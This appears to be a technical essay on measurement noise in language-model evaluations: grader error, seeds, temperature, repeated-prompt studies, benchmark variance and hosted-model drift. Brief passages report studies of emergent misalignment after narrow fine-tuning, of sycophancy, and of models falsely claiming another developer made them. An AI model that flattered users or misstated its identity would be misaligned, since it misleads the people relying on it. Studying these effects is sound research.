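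Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding can substantially affect the text at temperatures above 0. It probably matters much less for the score of a battery. Suppose rounding moves the probability of "Tern" at random between 0.55 and 0.65 from one request to the next, with an average of 0.6. Each answer then succeeds 60% of the time and has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, as if the probability had stayed at 0.6. Rounding adds to the variance of the score only if it moves the probabilities of several answers together, for example because a whole pass runs while traffic is light.

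### Repeatable answers and representative ones

Sampling software gets its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "Tern" if the number is below 0.6. A seed that gives 0.37 will produce "Tern" every time.

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same answer on a busy server. If rounding lowers the threshold from 0.600 to 0.598, a seed that gives 0.599 will produce "Plover" instead. This affects only 0.2% of seeds at that token, but a long answer has many tokens where it could happen. LMSYS therefore combines batch-invariant kernels with a separate seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature 0. In 50 trials of each test prompt, the normal mode produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

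Such guarantees hold only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues do not extend their guarantee to different hardware, kernel versions or number formats, any of which can change the arithmetic.

Deterministic serving is very useful for detecting a change. If the developer in the hour-apart case had used it with fixed seeds, a different answer to the same prompt would have ruled out chance and shown that something in the model, its instructions, the software or the hardware had changed. One changed answer still wouldn't have shown that the success rate had moved by a meaningful amount.

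A repeatable answer also doesn't reveal the success rate. If a developer runs the name probe twenty times with the same seed, they get twenty copies of one answer, so the estimated rate is either 0% or 100% when the true rate is 60%. If they use twenty different seeds and record them in advance, they get twenty independent answers and can still reproduce the measurement later.

Temperature 0 hides the success rate in a similar way. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of "Tern" from 95% to 55%. At temperature 0 the model still gives the right name every time, so the battery misses the change, although customers who use the model at temperature 1 now get the wrong name nearly half the time. If fine-tuning instead lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the same probe goes from always passing to always failing, although customers would hardly notice the change. A team should therefore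 test at the temperature its customers use.

### How the grader changes the success rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject an answer that meets the criterion, or accept one that doesn't. A rule that searches for the word "Tern" would reject "I'm T.E.R.N." and accept "I'm Plover, not Tern". Let the miss rate a be the share of true successes that the grader marks as failures, and the false-credit rate b be the share of true failures that it marks as successes. If p is the true success rate:

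observed success rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, which statisticians have long used for imperfect tests.

If a grader misses 10% of successes and gives false credit to 20% of failures, a reference model with a true success rate of 0.9 has an observed rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A candidate with a true rate of 0.5 has an observed rate of 0.55. The errors shrink the true difference of 0.4 to 0.28 because they multiply every difference by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of successes missed and b is the share of failures given credit. Here that factor is 0.7.

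If a team knows a and b, it can reverse the formula:

true success rate = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct grades are known. The correction removes the bias on average but magnifies the noise. With the error rates above, a score of 8/8 becomes an impossible 114%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely separates successes from failures, because the denominator is close to zero. Grading eight short answers by hand is probably easier.

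The correction can also mislead a team that measures a and b on the reference model and then applies them to the candidate. Fine-tuning often changes how a model phrases its answers. If the candidate starts calling itself "Tern-2" and the grader rejects half of those answers, the observed success rate falls even though the model still gives an acceptable name.

### Separating the grader's noise from the model's

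A language model grader, unlike a fixed rule, writes its verdict token by token, so sampling and rounding can change its verdict on the same answer. Scores can therefore vary even when the tested model is perfectly stable. Suppose the tested model succeeds on all eight probes every time, and the grader rejects each answer at random with 10% probability. The model then scores 8/8 in only 43% of passes, and two passes get different scores almost two-thirds of the time.

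Regrading stored answers reveals how much of the variation comes from the grader. The developer asks a probe many times, saves the answers and grades each saved answer several times. Let r be the share of gradings in which a particular answer counts as a success. The law of total variance applies again, this time to the grades on a single probe:

variance of a grade = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r across the answers

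The average of r(1 − r) measures the grader's noise, since it comes from different verdicts on the same answer. The variance of r measures the model's contribution, which comes from differences between its answers. With only a few gradings per answer, chance errors in r make the model's contribution look too large, so the calculation needs an adjustment.

If the mistakes of the earlier grader (a = 0.1, b = 0.2) are random from one grading to the next and the model's true success rate is 0.5, half the model's answers have r = 0.9 and the other half have r = 0.2. The variance from the grader's noise is the average of 0.09 and 0.16, or 0.125, and the variance of r is 0.1225, so the grader accounts for about half the variation on this probe. If the developer takes the majority verdict of three gradings, the miss rate falls from 10% to about 3% and the false-credit rate from 20% to about 10%.

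Grading accounted for a smaller share of the variance in a large Microsoft test, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three chat products questions about office documents, collected three sets of answers from each product, and graded every set three times. The standard deviation of a product's accuracy was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers, but only 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same set. They concluded that money was better spent on new answers than on more grading. However, their grader was unusually consistent because each verdict was the majority vote of three different models on a narrow yes-or-no claim.

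Behaviour is often harder to grade than facts about a spreadsheet. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in Google's Gemini models. Four grader models each rated every response three times. Differences between the responses explained 67% of the variance in the ratings, and the rest was noise. Inconsistency between repeated ratings by the same grader accounted for 46% of that noise, and differences between graders accounted for roughly half. A developer who regrades answers with only one model would therefore miss much of the uncertainty in the grades.

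### How consistent model graders are

The newest grader models still give different grades to the same work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each against long lists of criteria. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

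The order was reversed on individual criteria, where Claude repeated its rating all four times in about 93% to 95% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in about 88% to 90%. The overall grade depends on meeting every criterion in a group, so one changed rating can change it. Claude changed fewer ratings, but its changes more often fell on criteria that decided the grade. A team that requires success on every probe in a battery faces the same problem. If each of eight grades has an independent 95% chance of staying the same on regrading, all eight stay the same only 66% of the time.

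These figures probably overstate the noise in an identity battery, because judging a research paper is much harder than checking whether an answer contains a name. Preference judgments can also be difficult. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even Qwen 3, its most consistent grader on a set of chat conversations, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two fixed answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the task. As is often the case with probes, the disagreement was concentrated in some of the tasks, averaging 2.9% on about half of them and 23.6% on the rest. The choice was hard by design because both answers to each task were good.

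Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to numerical effects such as rounding. The order of the two answers may be another cause, since the main experiment varied it at random and one of the graders tended to prefer whichever answer came first. A grader that judges a single answer against a criterion isn't affected by answer order.

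A grader can be consistent without being right, since one that accepted every answer would give identical grades each time. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader's ratings didn't change between two runs, which gave it a perfect reliability coefficient of 1. Regrading with the same instructions also can't show how much the verdicts depend on the wording, so the main study used three paraphrases of the instructions. When Yagubyan tried a second wording with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

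## What repeated questioning of the same model has found

To measure within-probe variance, a researcher has to send a model exactly the same prompt several times. Many studies of unstable behaviour instead change something between runs, such as the wording of a question or the questions that come before it, so they measure sensitivity to the prompt. A model can be very sensitive to wording and still give the same answer every time the same wording is repeated.

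### Identity questions

Krishna and Jain came close to repeating an identity battery. They held ten conversations on each prompt with sixteen models at temperature 1. Each prompt was worded the same way every time, and only the follow-ups varied, because another model improvised them. The resulting rates therefore describe the whole procedure, including the questioner and the judge, as well as the answer to the opening prompt.

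Most of the prompts ask about the model's identity indirectly. One asks what the label would say in a future museum exhibit about the model, and another writes the question as a formula in logic. Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when asked directly, so these failure rates are probably much higher than "who made you?" would produce. The table shows how often four of the models made an outright false claim about their identity, out of ten conversations for each of the nine prompts without an image.

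| Prompt | Seed-2.0-Lite | Qwen3.5-Plus | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who has forgotten which model they subscribe to | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A museum label | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| The people to blame for the model's eloquence | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| A detective film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The building where its engineers worked | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| A user who has forgotten the model's creator | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
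| A technician's factory reset | 0 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| A formula in logic | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| A poem, then the truth about its creator | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Variance of the number of false claims in one pass** | 0.09 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The variances in the last row are sums of p(1 − p) over the nine prompts, so they are the same whether a false claim counts as a success or a failure. They are about 10% too low because each rate is estimated from only ten conversations. If each model had the same rate on every prompt, the variance would be about 2 in all four columns. Seed-2.0-Lite's variance is far lower. It would make three false claims in nine passes out of ten and two in the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 would usually make between three and seven.

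So for some models, but not all, most probes in a battery always succeed or always fail. The published outright-claim rates for MiniMax-M2.7 duplicate those of Gemma-4-31B, apparently by mistake, which leaves fifteen of the sixteen models with usable rates for each prompt. These give 165 model-prompt pairs. In 97 of them (59%), all ten conversations came out the same way, and in only 21 was the rate of false claims between 30% and 70%. Ten identical results don't prove that a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because a probe with a true success rate of 0.9 succeeds ten times out of ten about 35% of the time.

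The detective prompt asks the model which organisation a film detective would dramatically accuse of having made it. Qwen3.5-Plus named a wrong organisation in all ten conversations, but always indirectly, so the judge never recorded an outright claim. Its rate is therefore 0% under the strict rule and 100% under the rule that also counts hedged or fictional claims. The within-probe variance is zero under both rules, so repeating the prompt can't reveal that its low counts come from how indirect answers are scored.

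When models claimed the wrong developer, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Krishna and Jain's cheaper second design, averaging five conversations per prompt, is a rough replication for four of the models with usable rates. Seed-2.0-Lite again made no outright false claims on the same seven of its twelve prompts, but its rate on the subscription prompt fell from 100% to 70%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell on eight of its nine prompts, in one case from 80% to 33%. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that lopsided would occur 4% of the time.

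The difference between the two sets of rates isn't strong evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 changed. It had the most lopsided result of the four models, so some of the difference is due to selection. The second design also lowers rates slightly because it favoured prompts that had already drawn false claims. Prompts that happened to draw few at the start were run less often afterwards, so their rates had less opportunity to rise. The service that hosted the model could have changed too, and we can't separate these explanations using the two sets of rates.

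Some differences between model versions are too large for run-to-run variance to matter. The share of conversations with an outright false claim fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for its successor, K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Given the published rates for each prompt, a single pass of the twelve prompts would almost always rank the older and newer versions correctly. One pass is enough for a developer who expects a change that large.

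In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models for confusion about their identity. They collected identity questions from the internet, had language models expand them to a set of 77, and stopped questioning a model once it gave a confused answer. Seven models (26%) did so. The Chinese technology company iFlytek had earlier faced accusations that its Spark model was a rebranded ChatGPT, after Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. Spark wasn't among the seven, and by the time of the study it answered every identity question with the same short introduction.

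Li and colleagues varied their questions and report no identical repeats, so their results don't measure within-probe variance. The stopping rule also makes the "confused" label very sensitive. A model with a 1% chance of confusion on each question would still have a 54% chance of giving at least one confused answer in 77. Some of the twenty clean results might therefore have been "confused" on a second attempt.

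### Personality and other dispositions

Personality questionnaires are longer than most behavioural batteries but have the same problem. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million questionnaire responses for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Their standard set contains 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", and the model rates from 1 to 5 how well each one describes it. In the main experiment, they presented the statements in 250 random orders at temperature 0. Each run was a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers.

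Ratings of the same statement varied from run to run, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, though it may be less serious than that sounds. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Still, if a yes-or-no grader counted only 5 as a success, that model would have a success rate of 0.1, and its score would change between runs.

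Each statement kept the same wording across the 250 orders, but the prompt changed because it included a different sequence of earlier statements and answers each time. A second experiment replaced the statements with 100 paraphrases. Answers varied more under paraphrasing than under reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, while the nineteen smaller models showed no significant difference. None of these conditions repeats an identical prompt in an identical context, so the paper is evidence that order and wording matter, but it doesn't show how much the models would have varied without either change.

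In its tests of conversation history, smaller models became much more variable when they could see earlier questions and answers, while the four larger models became more consistent. Starting a fresh conversation for each probe therefore keeps the order of the probes from affecting a small model's answers. For a large model, a shared conversation could make answers look steadier than separate users would find them.

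Having the model write out its reasoning before answering generally increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model produces a different justification each time, which leads it to a different rating. That seems plausible, since a direct answer here is a single digit and involves one random choice, whereas a long chain of reasoning involves hundreds. But they ran these tests at temperature 0.6 and also shuffled the questions, so their results don't show how much of the added variation came from sampling and how much from question order.

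Fine-tuning can also change a disposition unevenly. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. They could partly predict this pattern from the original model's internal activity as it read each question, so the differences between questions can't all come from random variation in the answers. Testing for such a change with only a few questions will therefore involve a lot of question-sampling noise.

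### Exams and coding tasks

Researchers have repeated identical prompts more often for tests of knowledge and skill than for tests of behaviour. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 100 times per wording at temperature 0, and the models still gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts.

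When Meincke and colleagues required a correct answer in all 100 attempts at a question, the models did no better than random guessing, but they did do better than guessing when a majority was enough. Even a model that answered every question correctly 99% of the time would meet the stricter standard on only 37% of questions. If the standard were ten correct answers out of ten, the same model would meet it on 90%.

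They also compared a polite wording, "Please answer the following question", with a commanding one, "I order you to answer the following question". The wording changed the success rate on single questions by up to 60 percentage points, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. With 100 answers per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points on a question, so the largest effects are real. A developer who tidies up the wording of one probe between testing the reference model and the candidate could easily create a bigger difference than the fine-tuning did.

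In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models one or both of two multiple-choice tests, asking each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten. They ran most of the models on their own machines, which rules out hidden changes by a provider for those models.

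The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. Llama-3-8B was not trained to follow instructions, and the second model is the version that was.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 points | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 points | 11% |
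| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

In the second row, Llama-3-8B at temperature 1.0 gave varying answers to almost nine in ten questions, yet its accuracy hardly changed between runs. The chosen letter changes more often than the grade, because switching between two wrong options leaves the answer wrong. But accuracy is stable mostly because it is averaged over so many questions.

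The larger models were far more consistent, and Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency mostly affects small ones. This may not hold for long answers, because in most of the experiments the models generated only three tokens, enough for an answer letter but no reasoning.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed consistency as well as accuracy. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, Llama-3-8B answered 25% of questions consistently at temperature 1.0, while a medical model built on it answered 88% consistently. Other medical models were about as consistent as their base models, or slightly less so. A candidate can therefore have a different within-probe variance from its reference model, and a team that measures this variance on only one of them may misjudge the comparison.

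AI agents work through a task in many steps, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems to fix. They combined each model with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperatures, one of which was 0. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

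Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, so a team that chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have measured much weaker performance.

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise, and their figures support this. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would then differ by at least three points roughly one time in six. The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs are less useful here because such gaps tend to widen as the number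 of runs grows.

### How the designs compare

| Study | What changed between runs | Runs | Temperature | Does it capture within-probe variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and Jain | Follow-up questions only | 10 per prompt | 1 | Yes, mixed with variation in the follow-ups |
| Li and colleagues | The questions themselves | No repeats reported | Not reported | No |
| Tosato and colleagues | Order or wording | 250 orders, 100 paraphrases | 0, or 0.6 with reasoning | No |
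| Meincke and colleagues | Nothing, within each wording | 100 per question | 0 | Yes, without random sampling |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Nothing | 10 per temperature | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | Yes |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Nothing | 10 per combination | 0 to 1.0 | Yes |

Ten repeats are plenty for an average over hundreds of questions but give only a rough success rate for any one of them. A probe with a true success rate of 0.5 can easily succeed from two to eight times in ten. With 100 repeats, it would usually succeed 40 to 60 times. Of these studies, only the one by Meincke and colleagues has enough repeats to give reasonably precise success rates for single questions, but it covers two older models on questions that have little in common with a behavioural probe.

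### Why totals stay steady while answers flip

With the scaffold on which it averaged 34.4%, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. It therefore solved 37.4% of tasks in some attempts but not in others.

If 37.4% of the 500 tasks have mixed results over five attempts, then 75 to 100 tasks (15% to 20% of the total) differ between any two runs. For a task with success rate p, two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Five attempts are mixed with probability 5p(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − p)], which is always between 1.9 and 2.5 times as large.

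If the results of 90 tasks change for an unchanged agent, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so about 45 go each way and nearly cancel. The difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5 tasks. That moves the total score by only 1.9 percentage points, even though almost a fifth of the individual results have changed.

If success rates are fixed and attempts are independent, the same reasoning predicts a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview, and Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.5. For Devstral-2, a stronger coding model, the prediction is 1.0 to 1.2 points, and they observed 1.1. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but these results show no sign of the extra variation that Buran and Čadek found on other agent benchmarks.

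A score's standard deviation is √(average of p(1 − p) / number of questions), by the earlier variance formula. The average within-probe variance, p(1 − p), is roughly 0.09 for DeepSWE-preview. The table shows the resulting standard deviations for tests of different lengths.

| Number of questions | Grades that change between two passes, on average | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
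| 3 | 0.5 | 17 points |
| 8 | 1.4 | 11 points |
| 100 | 18 | 3 points |
| 500 | 90 | 1.3 points |
| 1,273 | 229 | 0.8 points |

The questions are equally unstable in every row. With three probes, usually at most one answer changes between runs. That change moves the score by 33 points, with no opposite change to cancel it. A developer who applied Llama-3-8B's standard deviation of 0.6 points to a three-probe test would read a move from 1/3 to 2/3 as a shift of more than fifty standard deviations, even though one ordinary change is enough to cause it.

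The borrowed figure is still unreliable after correcting for length. The formula needs the average variance of the probes in the battery, and an average over hundreds of exam questions or coding tasks is a poor guide to the variance of three questions on identity. Even a figure from the same model and topic can mislead. Kimi-K2.5 made outright false claims in 0, 9 and 10 out of ten conversations on the detective, eloquence and poem prompts respectively. A battery of those three prompts would have a standard deviation of 10 points, and its score would change between two passes 18% of the time. On the museum prompt and the two prompts about forgetful users, the counts were 7, 3 and 3. A battery of those three would have a standard deviation of 26 points, and its score would change 65% of the time.

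## Whether the hour of the run matters for hosted models

The calculations so far assume that a model's success rates stay fixed. This is safe for a model that developers run on their own machines, but a company can change a hosted model at any time. Some users also suspect that hosted models do worse when traffic is heavy. If they're right, the developer in the hour-apart case may have tested Tern first when traffic was heavy and then when it was light.

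### What can change behind a fixed name

The hidden instructions in a hosted model's system prompt can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on X. Such changes are especially likely to affect identity probes because a company may use the system prompt to tell the model its name.

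Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a period of poor answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. If the same share of Tern's requests were misrouted and the maker probe failed on all of them, the probe's success rate would drop from 0.95 to 0.80. The other two bugs affected one type of chip and lasted from a few days to almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, 2025), so two requests sent at the same moment could have been affected by different bugs or by none.

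Several companies often serve the same open model under the same name. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different providers and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, some cut answers short, and one never received the setting for how much the model should reason. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and deliberately scored those that still failed as wrong answers. If a developer's script does this by accident, scores could fall at busy times even though the model's answers are no worse.

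Demand for hosted models varies with the time of day. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's serving software, reports a week of traffic for three applications, with requests rising in the daytime and falling late at night. At busy times, a company could save computing power by shortening prompts, sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model, or restricting the tokens that the model can choose from. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, suggest such measures as possible causes of a daily rhythm in quality, but they don't show that any company uses them this way. Anthropic denies ever reducing Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but this is the company's own account and doesn't cover other companies' models.

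Slower responses at busy times are not evidence that a hosted model's answers are worse. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents how speed and availability under a single model name vary with the provider and the time of measurement. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, ran GPT-4.1 agents on a particle physics problem over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed about the same. Results varied so much from run to run that they could have missed a small difference in performance.

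### How often a change falls within a given hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often hosted models change. The study monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. One provider, Nebius AI, wouldn't discuss them in detail but said it made changes regularly.

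If the monitoring covered every endpoint for four full months, there was about one suspected change per 15,000 hours. Some endpoints may have been monitored for less time, so the true rate could be higher. Even at ten times this rate, the chance of a change in a given hour would be 1 in 1,500. The two scores in the hour-apart case are at most four times as likely under drift as under chance, so the probability that drift explains them would still be below 0.3%.

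This estimate applies to lasting changes. The study looked for shifts in the probabilities of a single output token compared with their recent values, so it would probably miss a brief routing error or a small daily cycle.

### Three months of one physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such a rhythm directly. They sent the same physics question to one dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1. The question listed four statements about batteries and bulbs, only one of which was correct. Each answer received a quarter of a point for every statement it classified correctly. Using a dated snapshot rules out an announced version change, but the hardware and serving software could still have changed.

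The scores of the 6,930 answers averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260, and showed no upward or downward trend over the three months.

They then averaged each group of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in these ten-answer averages to the six waves, and estimate that the waves together move the average score by 0.139 between their highest and lowest points.

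There are good reasons to doubt this result. To find out how strong each wave would look by chance, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the averages into random order 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm. They counted a frequency as significant if its strength in the real data exceeded 95% of its shuffled values. This gives each frequency a 5% chance of a false alarm. Their settings produce 87 frequencies, so pure noise would yield four or five significant waves on average, and they found six. They describe no correction for the number of frequencies. If the 87 tests were independent, noise would produce six or more significant waves about a quarter of the time.

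The periods also fit a daily rhythm poorly. A daily rhythm should normally produce a 24-hour wave, and none stood out. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the daily pattern changes over the week, which would replace the 24-hour wave with one of 28 hours and one of 21. The 21.0-hour wave fits this well and the 30.9-hour wave less so. They explain the 9.6-hour wave in the same way, as part of a twelve-hour rhythm that they say should produce waves of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but their own formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

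The figure of 20.3% is probably too high as well. A sine wave with amplitude A has a variance of A²/2. The six listed amplitudes lie between 0.0144 and 0.0165, and their squares add up to about 0.0014. Tschisgale and Wulff divided this sum by the variance of the averages. Going by the listed amplitudes, they should have divided half of it, which gives a share of about 10%. Noise alone could produce a share of that size. In pure noise, six typical frequencies out of 87 would account for about 7% of the variance, and six unusually strong ones would account for more.

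The ten calls at each time point also allow a simpler check that doesn't involve waves. If every answer came from the same fixed distribution, an average of ten answers would have a tenth of the variance of a single answer, or 0.260²/10 = 0.0068. Any drift would make the averages vary more than this. The published percentage gives their actual variance as 0.0014/0.203 = 0.0069.

| | Variance of the ten-call averages |
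|---|---|
| Expected from chance alone | 0.0068 |
| Implied by the published figures | 0.0069 |
| Expected if the time of day and week caused a fifth of it | 0.0083 |

With about 700 averages, the variance should fall within roughly 10% of its expected value. The implied variance is almost exactly what chance would produce, and well below what a rhythm of the claimed size would require. A rhythm half as strong is harder to rule out, and other models or tasks might behave differently. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend repeating the test with other tasks, other providers, and models run on local machines, which have no shared traffic.

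Even taken at face value, the rhythm would barely affect a small battery's scores. The swing of 0.139 is the difference between the best and worst moments in the whole cycle, and it is about half the standard deviation of 0.29 for a three-probe score when all three success rates are 0.5. Going by the listed amplitudes and periods, the six waves together could move the average by at most about 0.03 in an hour. If the success rate of Tern's name probe rose from 0.5 to 0.53 within the hour, while the other two probes stayed at 1 and 0, the chance of scoring 1/3 and then 2/3 would rise from 25% to 26.5%.

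### A benchmark that runs once a day

Daily benchmarks raise the same question over longer periods. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives models just over 100 short tests in 11 groups. One group has five questions about the model itself, such as which model it is. The tests run at 2 a.m. Eastern time, and each model gets one attempt per test. Most models take the tests every day, but the most expensive ones take them less often.

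GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 but scored lower on 23 and 26 August. Such reversals should be common even if neither model changes, because the two averaged 73% and 72% over the second half of August. If their scores varied as much as scores on DeepSWE-preview's coding tasks, each would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a model with a true lead of one point would score lower on about 40% of days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues instead take such reversals as a sign that models may improve or degrade after release.

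The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most. Neither could process images, so they took only four of the 11 groups of tests. The overall score is the average of the group scores, so changing one answer among the five questions about the model itself moves a DeepSeek model's score by 5 points, compared with 1.8 points for a model that took every group. The DeepSeek models' larger swings may therefore come from taking fewer groups of tests.

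A trial run in July provides weak evidence that a change to a hosted model affected its score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score so far, almost 75%, on 26 July and dropped slightly the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced on X that it had altered the model since its release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the drop. However, a record high is usually followed by a lower score even if the model hasn't changed. On 27 July, Command A+, from a different company, also fell behind two models it had led the day before. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% in late August, which doesn't suggest a lasting decline.

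It is also unclear what OpenAI changed. *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report from 30 July, describes how OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the GPU kernels that serve its models, which cut serving costs by 20%. New kernels can alter rounding, but the kernel work may have been separate from the change in question.

A real change in success rates can also mislead. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Chance would almost never produce a fall that large, even in a test of 100 questions. But critics including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would do far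 worse on such a test without losing any ability to tell the two apart. A team running a behavioural battery may want to detect a switch in the default answer, but it should check whether the model also gives the new answer where it's correct before concluding that an ability has disappeared.

### Sessions that separate drift from chance

GardenBench makes no repeat attempts within a day, so its results can't separate drift from chance. Suppose Tern's name probe always has a success rate of 0.5 on one service, while on another the rate is either 0 or 1 in any given hour, with equal probability. A developer who runs one pass an hour, even for a year, will see the same pattern on both services, a random sequence with about as many successes as failures. Ten passes within a single hour would almost certainly reveal the difference, because the steady service would give a mixture of successes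 and failures, while the changing service would give ten identical grades.

A *session* is a group of passes that a developer runs close together. If the success rates hold steady within each session but can change between sessions, then:

variance of session averages = variance from drift + (variance of one pass / passes per session)

The spread of scores within sessions estimates the variance of a single pass. The developer can then subtract the part due to chance from the variance of the session averages to estimate drift. With only one pass at each of two hours, the developer cannot measure the spread within a session and so cannot separate drift from chance.

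Suppose a developer runs ten passes of the Tern battery in each of six sessions. A single score has a variance of 0.2975/9, or about 0.033, so chance alone would give the session averages a variance of about 0.0033. If their observed variance is 0.010, three times as large, drift is a serious possibility, because chance would produce a ratio that high only about 2% of the time. But this design will miss most modest drift. It has an 80% chance of detecting drift only if the average success rate varies between sessions with a standard deviation of at least about 12 percentage points.

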